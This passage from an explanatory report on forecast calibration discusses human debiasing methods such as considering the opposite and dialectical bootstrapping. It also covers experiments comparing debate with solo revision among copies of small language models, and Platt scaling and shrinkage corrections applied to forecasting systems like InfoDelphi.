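| Miscalibration | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Discrimination | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Listing reasons cut overconfidence (the gap between the first two rows) from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The Brier score improved by 0.037, a large gain for people who received no new information. Slightly less than half of the improvement came from better calibration. The rest came from better discrimination and from choosing the right answer more often, but neither change was significant on its own.

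In a second experiment, 200 other people chose an answer and wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, before giving a probability. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference. Writing a contrary reason significantly lowered miscalibration, from 0.015 to 0.009. Writing one of each lowered it by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, but this drop was not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supporting reasons don't help than that contrary reasons help only when written without a supporting one.

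People seem to think of supporting reasons without prompting. Koriat and colleagues analysed the lists from the first experiment and found that confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and hardly at all with the strength of the first reason against it. Contrary reasons were also harder to produce. Of the 66 people who had to write only contrary reasons, 11 wrote mostly or only supporting ones. A rival who disagrees has an advantage because they have already thought of reasons for the other answer.

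Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest in *Categorical Confidence* that the few methods that reduce overconfidence may work by hinting at how people should change their numbers. Asking for reasons why an answer might be wrong hints that they should lower their confidence, which is a less flattering explanation for the improvement. People who take the hint will become better calibrated if they were overconfident and worse calibrated if they were too cautious, as the small AI models were when they forecast the World Cup.

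Considering the opposite can also change how people judge evidence. *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Instructions to consider the opposite possibility, or materials that made it more noticeable, reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

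These experiments measured bias, not the accuracy of probabilities. They are still relevant to deliberation, because a forecaster who reads a rival's rationale is also evaluating new evidence about a belief they already hold. Considering the opposite might therefore help people learn from a rival's rationale, as well as correct their forecasts when they have no rival.

Listing arguments against a number that someone else provides can also weaken anchoring on it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found this effect among experts. A forecaster could do the same with a crowd forecast or a market price, although an accurate price often deserves more weight than people give it.

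### A second estimate from the same person

People can also make two estimates and average them. This helps only if the two have different errors, and a second guess usually repeats the mistakes of the first. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a remedy called dialectical bootstrapping in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009). After the first estimate, people consider how its assumptions might be wrong and make a second estimate based on different ones. This is meant to make one person's errors more diverse (Herzog and Hertwig, 2013).

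According to MindBlog's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009), the original experiment had 101 students at the University of Basel date 40 historical events. Some used the new method, and a control group gave their best estimate twice. The Psychologist reports that averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1% with the new method and by 0.3% in the control group. The new method helped 72% of the people who used it.

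The small gains suggest that each person's two estimates still had similar errors. Reducing a typical error by 4.1% reduces the squared error by about 8%. The earlier formula for averaging correlated errors then gives a correlation of roughly 0.84 between the errors of the two estimates, compared with 0.99 for the control group. These figures are rough because second estimates based on unusual assumptions may be less accurate than first ones.

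Another person's estimate seems to help much more. In Yaniv's first experiment, students also dated historical events, and seeing one other student's answer reduced their average error by about 20%, from 56 years to 45. That is nearly five times the gain from dialectical bootstrapping, even though Yaniv's students gave the other answer too little weight. The two experiments used different events and different measures of accuracy, so the ratio is only approximate.

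The difference makes sense, because a person's second estimate can draw only on what that person already knows. Someone who has never heard of an event can question their assumptions about it but can't supply its date. Still, a second estimate takes little time, and it may be the best option for someone working alone.

### Copies of a model that revise alone

Schneider and Schramm couldn't tell whether their models improved by reading each other or by thinking again, because no model revised its answer alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) included that comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*, using ten copies of one small model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama 3.1-8B. In the debate condition, each copy answered and then revised its answer twice, each time after reading the other nine copies' answers and short rationales. In the other condition, each copy saw only its own previous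 answer before each revision. In both conditions, the most common final answer became the group's answer.

The maths test used word problems with unusually large numbers, and the exam test used multiple-choice questions in five subjects, including college physics and accounting. Usage is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The confidence gap is how many percentage points more confident copies with right answers were than copies with wrong ones.

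| Test and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: alone | Tokens: debate | Tokens: alone | Confidence gap: debate | Confidence gap: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Maths, Ministral | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Maths, Llama | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Exam, Qwen | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
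| Exam, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Exam, Llama | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Copies that revised alone were more accurate than copies that debated in all six cases, and debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Even without debate, confidence was a poor guide to which copies were right, because they were extremely confident about everything. Debate made it a worse guide. After debating the maths problems, copies of Ministral reported an average confidence of 98% but were individually right 14% of the time.

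Revising alone helped a great deal in some cases. In the first round, at least one of the ten copies of Qwen had the right answer to only 39.7% of the maths problems. After the copies revised alone, their vote was right on 61.0%, so they must have solved many problems that none of them had solved at first. Part of this gain may have come from more room to work, since the copies had to keep their first answers to four lines. Researchers who compared debate only with first answers would have credited the whole gain to debate.

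The improvement during debate may not have come from the relevant rationales. When the copies instead read rationales for unrelated problems from the same test, Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems was 63.2%, significantly higher than in debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful methods of calculation.

Llama's differences in the table were not significant on either test. Qwen's six-point difference on the exam questions shrank when the researchers made the model's answers more random. Debate then scored 61.7% and revising alone 60.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The rationales were also at most about 100 words long, so the experiment didn't test whether copies could learn from a detailed argument.

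None of these tasks was a forecast. A model that reconsiders a maths problem can find and confirm an arithmetic mistake, but forecasts often can't be checked this way. Sarfati and colleagues found that written reasoning improved a forecasting model's accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points over its immediate answers, so reconsidering may help less for forecasts than for these tasks.

### Correcting forecasts with a formula

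If a forecaster's probabilities are regularly too high or too extreme, a formula can correct them without any further thought. The usual method is Platt scaling, which adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

ln(new odds) = a × ln(old odds) + b

Statisticians choose a and b to give the best scores on past questions. Forecasts move towards 50% when a is below 1 and away from it when a is above 1. A negative b lowers every forecast. Extremizing is the special case where b is zero and a is above 1. Alur and colleagues describe Platt scaling as a general form of extremizing, which fits their finding that language models tend to hedge.

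*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* gives an example of the opposite correction for InfoDelphi, the system that gives copies of a model partly different documents. The best values on its 250 Polymarket questions were a = 0.562 and b = −0.508. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The formula gives 0.562 × 1.386 − 0.508 = 0.271, which means odds of about 1.31 to 1, or 57%. A forecast of 20% only moves to 22%, so the formula corrects a tendency to be too confident that events will happen.

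Metaculus tested Platt scaling on the bots in its tournaments in the first half of 2025. It improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant. The gain on yes/no questions is twice the 0.008 that small models gained from discussing the World Cup. The bots and questions were different, so this comparison doesn't prove that Platt scaling is better than discussion, but Platt scaling takes much less computation.

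### How much of InfoDelphi's advantage a formula can match

The researchers used a simpler formula, called shrinkage, for InfoDelphi's final forecasts. It moves forecasts above 30% halfway towards 30%, and forecasts below 30% a fifth of the way. For example, an average forecast of 80% becomes 55%, and one of 10% becomes 14%. The researchers also applied shrinkage to the rival methods.

The table shows the results on the Polymarket questions. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures discrimination as the chance that the forecast was higher for an event that happened than for one that didn't.

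| Method | Brier score before shrinkage | Brier score after shrinkage | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, one forecast | 0.2063 | 0.1738 | 0.678 |
| Ordinary debate | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.711 |
| Split documents, no exchange | 0.1698 | 0.1596 | 0.744 |
| Split documents, rationales exchanged (InfoDelphi) | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.757 |

Shrinkage improved debate's score by 0.0165, which brought it level with InfoDelphi's unadjusted score. A fair comparison applies shrinkage to both systems, and InfoDelphi then leads by 0.0075, although this lead is not significant. Comparing adjusted debate with unadjusted InfoDelphi would suggest that splitting the documents and exchanging rationales had achieved nothing.

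The shrinkage formula also improved the score more than exchanging rationales did. When three copies worked without reading each other's rationales, shrinkage brought their score to 0.1596, better than the 0.1647 they scored by exchanging rationales without shrinkage. The exchange improved the score by 0.0051 without shrinkage but by only 0.0021 with it, so more than half of its apparent benefit disappeared once the formula made part of the same correction.

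The researchers chose the formula's three constants using the same 250 questions, so these scores may overstate how well it works. Only 23.2% of the events happened, and a formula that pulls high forecasts down towards 30% benefits from that. To check for this, they repeatedly chose the constants on four fifths of the questions and scored InfoDelphi on the rest. Its score was 0.1558, no worse than before.

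The 231 FutureX questions provide a better test, because they weren't used to choose the constants. Shrinkage improved debate's score there from 0.2433 to 0.2064 and InfoDelphi's from 0.2212 to 0.2006. Platt scaling with the values from the Polymarket questions also improved InfoDelphi's score, but only to 0.2069. A fixed anchor of 30% would still be a poor choice for questions where most events happen. The researchers recommend estimating the anchor from outcomes, and 30 resolved questions were enough in their simulations.

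### Why a formula can't replace missing information

Shrinkage left every AUC in the table unchanged because it moves forecasts up or down without changing their order. If a method ranked an event that happened below one that didn't, it still does after shrinkage. Debate's AUC stayed at 0.711 and InfoDelphi's at 0.757, even though their Brier scores moved closer together.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives 90% to half of a set of questions and 30% to the other half. The events happen 70% of the time in the first half and 10% of the time in the second, so the Brier score is 0.19. Recalibration changes the 90% forecasts to 70% and the 30% forecasts to 10%, which improves the score to 0.15. No formula that uses only the probabilities can do better, because it must change equal forecasts by the same amount.

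Now suppose rivals' rationales contain facts that split the first group in half, with 90% of the events happening in one half and 50% in the other. A forecaster who uses those facts correctly can score 0.13. This further gain comes from discrimination and requires information that the original probabilities didn't contain.
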